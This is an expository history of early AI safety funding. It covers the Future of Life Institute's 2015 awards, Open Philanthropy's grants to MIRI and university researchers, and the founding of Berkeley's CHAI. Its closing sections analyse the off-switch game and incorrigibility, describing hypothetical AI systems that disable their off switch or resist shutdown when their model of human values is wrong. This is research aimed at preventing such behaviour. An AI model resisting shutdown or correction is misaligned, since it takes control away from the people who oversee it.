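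Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan received $200,000 to study trading programs in financial markets. His team planned to simulate many automated traders, search for conditions that make a market unstable, and trace how a sudden mispricing could grow into a wider panic. Such a panic could happen even if every program did exactly what its owner intended, so the team hoped to design market rules and monitoring tools rather than fix individual programs.

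### The awards by subject and type of risk

In the table below, an award's subject is based on what the team proposed to produce, and its risk type is based on the harm the project aims to prevent, according to its summary. Each award counts in full under one subject and one type. The last type covers awards whose summaries mention no particular harm, or mention several without putting one first.

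| Subject | Accident | Misuse | Structural | No single type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning | 8; $1,414,689 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8; $1,414,689 |
| Verification and robustness | 8; $1,311,862 | 1; $98,532 | 0 | 0 | 9; $1,410,394 |
| Explanation | 1; $200,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1; $200,000 |
| Foundations | 4; $581,800 | 0 | 1; $200,000 | 0 | 5; $781,800 |
| Policy and strategy | 3; $336,644 | 1; $136,918 | 2; $276,318 | 4; $1,699,260 | 10; $2,449,140 |
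| Education | 2; $291,757 | 0 | 1; $69,000 | 1; $88,050 | 4; $448,807 |
| **Total** | **26; $4,136,752** | **2; $235,450** | **4; $545,318** | **5; $1,787,310** | **37; $6,704,830** |

The individual awards, by lead researcher and in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

| Subject | Type of risk | Awards |
|---|---|---|
| Value learning | Accident | Russell 343, Rossi 275, Evans 227, Conitzer 200, Weld 200, Ouyang 100, Christiano 50, Sotala 20 |
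| Verification and robustness | Accident | Liang 255, Ermon 250, Dietterich 200, Platzer 200, Ziebart 134, Li 122, Aiken 101, Weller 50 |
| Verification and robustness | Misuse | Rubinstein 99 |
| Explanation | Accident | Veloso 200 |
| Foundations | Accident | Fallenstein 250, Steunebrink 197, Herd 98, Ramana Kumar 37 |
| Foundations | Structural | Parkes 200 |
| Policy and strategy | Accident | Cotton-Barratt 120, Asaro 117, Baum 100 |
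| Policy and strategy | Misuse | Roff 137 |
| Policy and strategy | Structural | Wellman 200, Webb 76 |
| Policy and strategy | No single type | Bostrom 1,500, Wooldridge 125, Grace 49, Selman 25 |
| Education | Accident | Wallach 180, Salamon 112 |
| Education | Structural | Vardi 69 |
| Education | No single type | Steinhardt 88 |

Accident research accounts for 62% of the money, structural risk for 8% and misuse for 4%. These shares depend most on how Bostrom's center is classified. It has no single type here because its summary mentions both "bad actors", such as irresponsible governments, and dangers from the technology itself. Counting it as accident research would raise the accident share to 84%, and excluding it would raise that share to 79%.

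Heather Roff's study of autonomous weapons is the hardest project to classify. She worked with the campaign group Article 36 on what "meaningful human control" over such weapons requires. Her award counts as misuse because anyone who fires a weapon means to do harm, but it could also count as accident risk, since a weapon might pick the wrong target, or as structural risk, since such weapons might lead to an arms race. Without her award, the misuse category would contain only Benjamin Rubinstein's $98,532 award for software that tests how an attacker could fool a learning system or corrupt its training data.

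Michael Webb's study of tax policy in an automated economy and Moshe Vardi's summit on the future of work count as structural because AI can displace workers without any system failing. Someone who reserves "structural" for rivalry between companies or states would put these two grants, which total $145,318, in another category. Peter Asaro's work on legal liability falls under accidents because it mostly concerns harm that nobody intended, although the law usually acts after the harm occurs.

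The subjects assigned to several projects are also debatable. Ramana Kumar planned to use formal verification to understand agents that reason about their own modification, so his project is under foundations. David Parkes proposed economic theory for systems of many AI agents, which could equally count as strategy. Dietterich's title includes the word "explanation", and moving his award to that row would double it. Long Ouyang wanted software that writes programs by inferring what a user means, which is a modest form of value learning but would also make software more capable.

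Accidents would still be the largest category after any of these changes. Open Philanthropy could not share the rejected proposals, so readers cannot tell from the awards alone whether the panel preferred accident research or mostly received proposals for it.

### The expected split and the result

The call's categories differ from the subjects above. In the comparison below, computer science includes value learning, verification and robustness, explanation and foundations. Policy includes only the center and four studies of forecasting and strategy. The other five policy and strategy awards fall under law, ethics and economics.

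| Field | Expected share | Actual share | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 57% | $3,806,883 |
| Policy | 20% | 27% | $1,793,930 |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 10% | $655,210 |
| Education | 15% | 7% | $448,807 |

Policy received more than its expected share because of one award. The center's $1.5 million alone exceeded the $1.2 million that the institute had expected to spend on policy, and the four other policy studies shared $293,930.

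The shortfall in law, ethics and economics depends on how one classifies machine ethics, the attempt to build moral rules into AI systems. The call listed it under law and ethics, but computer scientists led the work. If the awards to Vincent Conitzer, Francesca Rossi and Daniel Weld are counted under law, ethics and economics, that category's share rises to 20% and computer science's falls to 47%.

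Education received less than half its expected share under either count. Two of its four awards, worth $199,807 together, went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and to a summer program it ran for gifted high school students. The first award was for a workshop for 45 promising AI students, mostly the audience the call was meant to reach, while the high school students were years away from doing research.

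## How Open Philanthropy chose its early grants

In the 2015 competition, Open Philanthropy could rely on the Future of Life Institute's review panel. When it began making AI safety grants of its own, it had no panel and no machine learning researchers on staff. It turned to a few young researchers its staff already knew well, and in one difficult case it also commissioned reviews from outside academics.

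### Why AI became a priority for 2016

Karnofsky made the case for AI using Open Philanthropy's usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. His argument for importance rested on an estimated 10% chance of "transformative AI", AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, within 20 years. He was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. In his post for Open Philanthropy, he argued that the stakes were more than ten times those of any US policy cause he had examined, enough to make up for there being only a 10% chance that the work would be relevant in that time.

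He did not think a globally catastrophic accident was likely, because he expected people to take precautions. The argument depends on the size of the possible harm, so it will not persuade anyone who distrusts expected-value reasoning about unlikely disasters.

In considering how neglected the field was, Karnofsky noted that Musk, the main donor of 2015, was now focusing on OpenAI. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. He conceded that company laboratories might eventually do all the relevant work, which would make Open Philanthropy's grants unnecessary.

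Karnofsky argued that the cause was tractable because researchers could start at once on technical problems such as learning people's values, detecting large changes in a system's input data and preventing a reinforcement learning agent from taking control of its own reward. He added that grants could be worthwhile even if the results proved useless, because they would increase the number of technically trained people thinking about the risks. That argument makes the tractability test much easier to pass, since almost any competent project trains people. But he also said the field would grow best if the research was good and plausibly useful.

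Karnofsky thought both accidents and misuse could cause a global catastrophe, but the technical problems he discussed mainly concerned accidents. For misuse, he wanted institutions with policy expertise to study how governments and companies should respond to different scenarios. He also worried that people paid to discuss misuse would have an incentive to draw attention to it and so encourage premature regulation. He thought regulation at that time would probably do harm. A funder with this worry has a reason to move more slowly on misuse, even if it considers both dangers equally serious.

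Daniel Dewey, who became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, later discussed "strategic risks" in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. These are similar to structural risks and come from the way powerful actors respond to the prospect of transformative AI. He thought the effective altruism community had historically given them less emphasis.

Open Philanthropy's main commitment for 2016 was senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Karnofsky saw few "shovel-ready" grants that staff could investigate quickly, and expected to spend much of the year meeting researchers and learning about the subject. He thought this early work would help Open Philanthropy find better grants later, though waiting for more groups to ask for money would have left staff free for other causes. He planned to review this commitment after about a year.

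### The technical advisors

Karnofsky first came across the argument about AI risk in 2007 and wondered why so few experts seemed concerned. He guessed that they had strong reasons and had not bothered to explain them. By September 2016, when he described changing his mind in an Open Philanthropy post, he had concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise. The risks combined technical and social questions and did not belong to any one branch of computer science. Open Philanthropy still wanted researchers, rather than nontechnical staff, to judge technical work.

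In Coefficient Giving's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky named Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as the three advisors he had consulted most about the future of AI. He called them "close friends" he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and acknowledged that they were fairly junior and unrepresentative of the field. Paul Christiano was also an advisor. By September 2016, according to MIRI (2016), Amodei worked at OpenAI, Olah at Google Brain, Christiano at Berkeley and Steinhardt at Stanford.

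The advisors helped forecast when transformative AI might arrive. Karnofsky distrusted surveys because respondents usually gave quick guesses, so the advisors listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI systems could not. They refined the list with three other early-career researchers and discussed how each problem might be solved. If the list was short and some solutions overlapped, a few breakthroughs might be enough. The group's combined views implied at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

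Open Philanthropy also asked its advisors which technical problems mattered most and had them review proposals. All four co-wrote the June 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Open Philanthropy soon expressed interest in funding work on the problems the paper described.

Open Philanthropy therefore depended heavily on a very small group, whose judgments affected the case for funding the cause as well as the choice of grants. If the advisors shared a mistaken view of deep learning, for instance, Open Philanthropy could overestimate the urgency of the problem and the value of the research it was funding.

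Karnofsky saw the danger of an "echo chamber" and looked for outside opinions, especially from skeptics. Open Philanthropy asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers it did not know well and held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. Staff met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers seemed generally supportive. But most had spent little time on the subject, and a few prominent researchers who might have been highly skeptical declined to talk. The conversations showed that most researchers did not find the cause absurd, but did little to test the advisors' detailed forecasts.

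### Friends, former colleagues and disclosure

Staff, advisors and grantees often knew one another. Dewey had worked at FHI and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI, and Open Philanthropy funded all three. Christiano and Steinhardt had won awards in the 2015 program. Karnofsky presented such connections as an advantage because they gave Open Philanthropy access to the people who had thought most about the risks.

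The largest grant of the period involved closer ties. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI, where Amodei worked, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Under Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, decision-makers consider relationships before they approve a grant. Until August 2017, it also disclosed these relationships in its public grant write-ups. It then stopped doing so by default and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, because it thought some disclosures needlessly intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that were important to the case for a grant.

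Privacy is a reasonable concern, but the change made it harder for outsiders to tell when friendship might have influenced a decision. A stricter policy would have kept people with close ties to a grantee out of decisions about it. That would have excluded some of the people who knew the grantee best, and in such a small field, a reviewer with no ties to anyone might have known too little to judge the work.

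### The review of MIRI's papers

MIRI was the hardest applicant to judge. It worked outside academia on problems that few other people studied, and most of its research was on what it called highly reliable agent design. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* described this as the search for an agent architecture that would reliably pursue its objectives even in situations its programmers had never imagined. It also claimed that this challenge, one of three in the agenda, had the most research questions that were tractable at the time.

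A central topic was logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to statements that logic already settles but that would take too long to check. For example, the trillionth decimal digit of pi is fixed, but someone who has not calculated it might reasonably give each of the ten possible digits a 10% chance. MIRI wanted a general theory of such judgments because any real machine has limited time to reason.

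Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. It also asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, partly to show what additional hires might contribute. Choosing recent results reduced a conflict of interest, because Christiano might have been involved in some of the older work. Four of the results dealt with logical uncertainty and one with how a system can reason reliably about computations similar to its own.

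Two of the four advisors reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, on "logical induction", and wanted to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano therefore reviewed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda as a whole. Finally, the advisors met for a day with Dewey, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, the program officer in charge of the grant.

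Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The clearest exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on formal proofs about a proof system, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The reviewers disagreed most about an unpublished draft by Vadim Kosoy. Open Philanthropy summarized the advisors' view of the total output as roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

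The advisors also disagreed about the agenda's potential. Some thought that solving its problems could be useful but would be difficult. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was generally the most optimistic. But the advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Karnofsky had made AI a priority largely because transformative AI might come that soon, so this weighed heavily against MIRI.

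MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they had too little time for discussion. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence of the research's quality. The praise for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper somewhat weakens this explanation, since it shows that an outsider could recognize good work by MIRI. But that paper was closer to an established specialty than the work on logical uncertainty.

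### The first grant and MIRI's reply

Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for giving MIRI any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The highest figure, probably with a two-year commitment, would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* records an award of $500,000 in August 2016. That was about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget and similar to what Open Philanthropy expected to recommend for strong, though not the strongest, academic grantees.

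The grant to MIRI was partly a hedge against Open Philanthropy's own misjudgment. If MIRI's research was better than it looked, other funders were unlikely to notice. Open Philanthropy also valued having some people in the field who were pessimistic about standard approaches, and it wanted to recognize MIRI's early work on value alignment, which MIRI had written about in depth since 2001. A minor reason was that MIRI's senior staff had spent so much time on the review that they deserved something for taking part.

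However, Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of value alignment, or reluctant to work on it. It also worried that MIRI had little contact with academia and little practical experience of machine learning. MIRI had announced a second research agenda, closer to machine learning, in May 2016, but had done too little work on it to review.

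MIRI said that most of the criticisms were reasonable or needed a longer conversation, and that the detail of the reviews was valuable. It disagreed about two papers whose results the reviewers had considered unimportant. Those results had led directly to logical induction, so MIRI was more confident than the reviewers that they had been important steps. It suggested that it might have explained the work badly, or that the work's importance might have been hard to judge from the papers alone. Both explanations were plausible, but either way Open Philanthropy had to decide before anyone could see where the work would lead.

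### Dewey's assessment in 2017

Dewey published his own view of highly reliable agent design in 2017. As he understood the argument for it, advanced AI will have an enormous effect on the world, and people may be unable to correct a powerful system once it is running. If its designers lack a satisfactory theory of how it should reason and make decisions, they will make mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic. Basic research might produce such a theory, as it had in other sciences.

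He agreed with much of this but doubted that MIRI's theories would describe the first advanced systems. He knew of no case in which a complete, axiomatic theory of how an agent should reason had helped anyone design or fix an AI system. He also thought a very promising approach would have attracted more support from AI researchers, particularly advisors who took the risks seriously. For these reasons, he estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would help significantly, assuming people did little other alignment research.

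His estimate fell to about 10% when he considered the alternatives. The one he found most promising drew heavily on Christiano's ideas and involved training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrated or approved. Such a system could have an imperfect model of human values, as long as the model was good enough for the system to ask users before doing something they might hate. Designers could improve it from there. Much of this was also untested, and Christiano's approach had received less outside criticism than MIRI's, which may have made it look better.

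Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied that early design choices that seem small can be very hard to undo. His example was the C programming language, whose designers in the early 1970s chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, that choice was still a major source of security flaws. Soares hoped that basic theory would help designers avoid similar mistakes in advanced AI.

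Dewey thought a 10% chance of significant help justified some funding, especially as few others were likely to support the work. However, he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants at the time to come from bringing more people into the field, and MIRI's program had attracted few AI researchers. He thought MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

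### The second grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years. This was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate. The total was also more than the $3 million over two years that Open Philanthropy had decided against giving MIRI in 2016.

The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to logical statements and improving them over time. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) that it had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other AI grants since 2016, so it was less worried that a large grant to MIRI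 would look like an outsized endorsement of its approach.

Open Philanthropy remained skeptical, on balance, after weighing its advisors' opinions and arguments, but it had become more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. When a grant depends on an unlikely but large success, one well-informed enthusiast can reasonably count for more than several indifferent reviewers. But a funder that keeps consulting people may eventually find an enthusiast for almost anything, and an enthusiast who was already interested in AI safety is not a randomly chosen reviewer. Open Philanthropy recognized the limits of a single review and said it would not generally make a comparable grant on that basis alone.

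### Grants to university researchers

Open Philanthropy was meanwhile recruiting established machine learning professors. Its grants to them were much larger than the typical award in 2015, when many project grants averaged about $60,000 a year.

| Recipient | Total | Length | Average per year | Freedom to change direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 | General support |
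| MIRI, 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 | General support |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | $1,337,600 | 4 years | $334,400 | Agenda kept relatively open |
| Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, Montreal | $2,400,000 | 4 years | $600,000 | Bengio free to choose among AI safety projects |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $1,450,016 | 4 years | $362,504 | Free to adjust the initial focus |

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Liang $25,000 to spend time discussing a larger grant. He proposed to work on some of these four topics: defending machine learning systems against adversarial attacks, verifying their implementation, making them recognize what they do not know, and using ordinary language to tell them what to do. Liang expected to make progress that experiments could verify. He also thought the general principles were reasonably likely to apply to catastrophic risks, though that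 would be much harder to check.

The grant supported about 20% of Liang's research time and three graduate students. Two technical advisors recommended it, although they disagreed with Liang and with each other about parts of the proposal. Open Philanthropy decided to keep discussing the disagreements with Liang instead of settling on a fixed agenda, partly because he had once persuaded Dewey that a line of research was useful. It planned in-depth discussions roughly every six months. At the end of the grant, Open Philanthropy would consider the quality of the work, Liang's next steps and whether his group had brought students into the field. It later recommended another $1.5 million over three years for his research.

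The main reason for the Montreal grant was Bengio's influence on young researchers. Open Philanthropy (2017) understood that many of the most talented people in machine learning passed through his laboratory before moving to other universities or companies. It set the size of the grant by asking the professors how much extra money they could use. Bengio said $400,000 a year, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup of McGill University estimated $200,000 a year for their part. The advisors had reservations about some of Bengio's plans, but Open Philanthropy did not consider this a serious problem in such a new field. It would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on research it did not find promising.

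According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, the award to Levine and Dragan followed in October 2017. They planned to study how a badly specified objective can make a robot behave in subtly or obviously undesirable ways. Each would spend about 20% of their time on the work, with help from four graduate students. As with its grants to the other professors, Open Philanthropy hoped this one would help train young researchers as well as solve technical problems.

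Doubts about research plans thus kept MIRI's first grant small but did not stop Bengio from receiving everything he said he could use. Some of this difference was reasonable, because Bengio's laboratory trained many more machine learning researchers and already had an excellent record. But the difference in treatment also favored professors who could study safety with methods that other machine learning researchers respected. Most of these professors' topics concerned accidents, although Liang's work on adversarial attacks could also help against misuse.

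### Backing a person, a project or an institution

A project grant lets a funder compare results with a plan, as the Future of Life Institute intended to do with its annual reports. Project grants work well when researchers know what they want to build and how to test it. In a new field, the plan may soon be out of date, and a team bound to it may miss a better idea. Levine and Dragan's grant was a compromise because they started with a definite problem but could move on to another.

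Backing a person makes sense when the funder trusts a researcher's judgment more than any particular plan. It also leaves room for students' ideas, which was one reason Open Philanthropy gave Bengio so much freedom. But a professor with many other interests may drift back to ordinary machine learning or present existing work as safety research. Open Philanthropy could detect such drift through regular conversations, but could not learn from them what the professor would have done without the grant. This was especially uncertain for Bengio, whose laboratory was already fairly well funded. Dewey thought field growth was useful to track, though he was not sure that pursuing it was the right strategy. Counting new researchers is easier than measuring a reduction in risk, but a field can grow without making advanced AI any safer.

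An institution can employ people full-time in AI safety and continue after any one project ends. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI as an institution, and in 2016 it recommended $5,555,550 over five years for Stuart Russell's new center at Berkeley. It hoped the Berkeley grant would help establish AI safety as an academic field, as it explained in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. But general support also pays for activities that the funder would not have chosen. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute $100,000 for its general work, which included a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons that Open Philanthropy thought unlikely to change much. It also thought the institute would probably have raised most or all of the money from similar donors anyway, so the grant may have made little difference.

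## Founding the Center for Human-Compatible AI

Open Philanthropy had discussed supporting Stuart Russell's research with him several times before it made AI a priority for 2016. After that decision, they began discussing a new academic center. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, led by Russell. CHAI's launch notice, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), appeared on 29 August.

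### Why Open Philanthropy paid for a center

Russell's co-investigators and collaborators at Berkeley were the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern joined from Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja from the University of Michigan. Russell, Selman and Wellman had all won awards in the 2015 competition, so CHAI partly brought together people already working on the subject.

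Open Philanthropy listed four topics that the center might study:

- learning human values from several sources at once, such as text and video;
- objectives that contain partly defined or partly observable terms, such as "health" or "death";
- the structure of human values, given that people are inconsistent and have limited time to think;
- conceptual questions, such as how to trade one person's interests against another's and whether values stay stable over long periods.

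All four concern giving a machine the right objective, which is a way to prevent accidents. The list did not include misuse or rivalry between states.

Open Philanthropy expected a center to help in ways that separate projects could not. Researchers curious about AI safety would have somewhere to learn about and discuss it, and some might then build careers in it. Researchers already in the field could spend more time on it. A well-funded center at a major university would also help make the subject a normal part of machine learning. Open Philanthropy had begun studying how donors build new fields, and its impression was that successful efforts very often included new academic centers. This is weak evidence unless unsuccessful efforts included them less often.

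Russell himself was another reason. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI, and it thought he communicated well and had a good reputation throughout the field.

The same money would have paid for about 31 projects of the average size in the 2015 competition, or four grants like Percy Liang's at Stanford. Either choice would have supported a wider range of ideas, and a single failure would have wasted less of the money. A center concentrated the risk on one professor and his preferred approach. But its students would have colleagues working on related problems, which a researcher with an isolated project grant might not.

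### The first budget

The grant averaged $1,111,110 a year. Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant alone would have fallen about $390,000 to $890,000 short of the first-year estimate and covered about 16% of the later one.

Russell had other money for his own research and his students, but most of it was already committed or soon would be.

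| Source | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $340,000 |
| DARPA | $280,000 |
| Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity | $1,500,000 over ten years |

Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy made its grant without waiting for the result because competition was fierce and a decision was months away. Even the largest award would have added only $1 million a year. With Open Philanthropy's grant and the Leverhulme money, the center would have had about $2.3 million a year, a third of what Russell thought it could eventually use.

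Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a center of this kind without substantial new funding, and it knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. CHAI would therefore probably not have opened in 2016 without the grant. The grant had less influence on the center's first ideas, which Russell's group was already developing. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) quotes Russell as saying that work funded by the Future of Life Institute was already producing surprising ideas about safe AI, and that he hoped to find PhD students and postdocs to take it forward.

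### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The best known of those ideas builds on inverse reinforcement learning. A simple plan for value alignment is to have a robot infer a person's reward from her behavior and then adopt it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two flaws in this plan. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning would learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn to bring her coffee. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the person's reward. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person does the task as efficiently as possible. An efficient demonstration often doesn't teach the task well, because a good teacher would also explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee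 is.

Their alternative is a game between two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. Formally, the game is a tuple M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. S is the set of states of the world, and A_H and A_R are the actions open to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state after a pair of actions. The reward R depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ, drawn from the set Θ, which describes what the human wants. P₀ is the starting distribution over states and values of θ, and γ discounts later rewards. Both players see the state and each other's actions, but only the human knows θ. Since they share a reward, both gain when the human teaches the robot about θ.

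In one example, the players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expected her to act this way, and began with no view about θ, would learn only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.25, and it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each. The robot infers from this that her preferences are nearly equal and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

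Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation where a robot had to learn which parts of a map were valuable. When the demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, the robot learned where that spot was and little else. It learned much more when the demonstrator visited several good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach did better than the direct ones on every measure. But the demonstrator was a program that took the robot's learning method into account, which an ordinary user could not be expected to do.

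Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games were also very hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the difficulty by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human was perfectly rational. This made larger problems possible, though company laboratories were by then learning rewards more directly, from human comparisons.

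"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" came out in June 2016, two months before CHAI's launch, and developed the plan for which Russell had won his 2015 award. The Future of Life Institute and DARPA supported the paper, so Open Philanthropy's grant deserves more credit for CHAI's later work than for the paper's idea.

### The off-switch game

Russell and his co-authors pointed out in 2015 that a machine with a task to finish has a reason to resist shutdown. As Russell later put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In November 2016, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues) examined when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

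In their game, a robot is considering an action that would give a human utility U, which may be positive or negative. The robot does not know U, but its goal is to make the human's utility as high as possible. It moves first and has three choices:

1. act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a payoff of U;
2. switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
3. propose the action and wait, so that the human either allows it, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

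The incentive to wait, written Δ, is the expected payoff from waiting minus the better of the expected payoffs from the other two choices. If the human is rational, she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Then

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0)}.

The first term is what the robot would lose by switching itself off when the action was good, and the second is the harm it would do by acting at once when the action was bad. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than either alternative. If the robot thinks both a good and a bad result are possible, waiting is strictly better.

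*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Her utility from the booking is equally likely to be any value from −40 to 60.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | midpoint of −40 and 60 | 10 |
| Do nothing | | 0 |
| Ask Alice first | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 | 18 |

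Alice has a 60% chance of liking the hotel, with an average utility of 30 if she does. If she doesn't, she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 8 more than booking at once.

The advantage of asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth points out that the assistant might mishear Alice over a noisy connection. With these numbers, if it mishears her yes as a no, or the reverse, more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better by booking without asking.

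Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allowed for human error. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not have a large off switch within the child's reach. A robot generally has more reason to wait for a human decision when it is less certain of what people want and when they are better at choosing. But designers cannot make it as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use, and this problem worsens as the number of actions it can choose from grows. In a follow-up paper on obedience, CHAI researchers found that a machine performs best somewhere between perfect obedience and perfect obstinacy. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, infers that economic pressure for efficiency will tend to produce systems that sometimes ignore their users, which is close to a structural risk, although the research behind it was about accidents.

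### What if the machine has the wrong model?

Ryan Carey, whose research MIRI supported, made the main objection to the off-switch result. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a mistake in the machine's model of what people want can remove its incentive to accept shutdown. Such a mistake is also one likely cause of other safeguards failing, which is when an off switch is most useful.

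In his example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A machine with this error values the risky action at 2 or 54. It prefers that action whatever the human says, because no information about θ can correct the formula. In 5% of cases the error coincides with θ = 1 and the human loses 50. This lowers the expected value by 2.5, and since she can never gain more than 2, she is better off not using the machine.

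Adding an ordinary shutdown command does not help, because the faulty machine ignores it. If engineers build in an override that the machine must obey, the human can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. This also fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the override works. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

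CHAI accepted much of this. In his 2020 report, Russell acknowledges that a machine with a mistaken starting model may wrongly conclude that it already knows people's preferences perfectly, and then resist shutdown. He defends the game as a partial solution that states its assumptions openly, so researchers can argue about which ones hold. He could also point to inverse reward design, another CHAI project, in which the machine treats the reward its designers wrote down only as evidence of what they meant, reliable mainly in situations like those in its training. That would help with a badly chosen reward, but it could still fail if the code that interprets the evidence has an error.

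The reply is a reasonable defense of the research, but it is also a concession that nobody could rely on the result alone to control a powerful system. MIRI also argued that a machine has no further reason to defer to people once it has learned all it expects to learn from them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI is unsure only about the color, so it has a reason to accept correction about the color but not about making paperclips.

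Researchers have since tested the game's other assumptions. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, and the AI may then have a reason to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational, for instance if the assistant knew of a hotel discount that Alice had not seen. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that together guarantee that a machine playing a cooperative game accepts shutdown. One is that the machine knows everything the human has observed, which few real machines would. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes uncertainty as necessary for deference when the human is imperfectly rational, but does not claim that it is enough.

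### An unresolved forecast

When Open Philanthropy made the founding grant, it recorded a forecast so that it could later check its own judgment. It gave a 50% chance that in two years, by about August 2018, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one relevant technical advisor would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation in the field.

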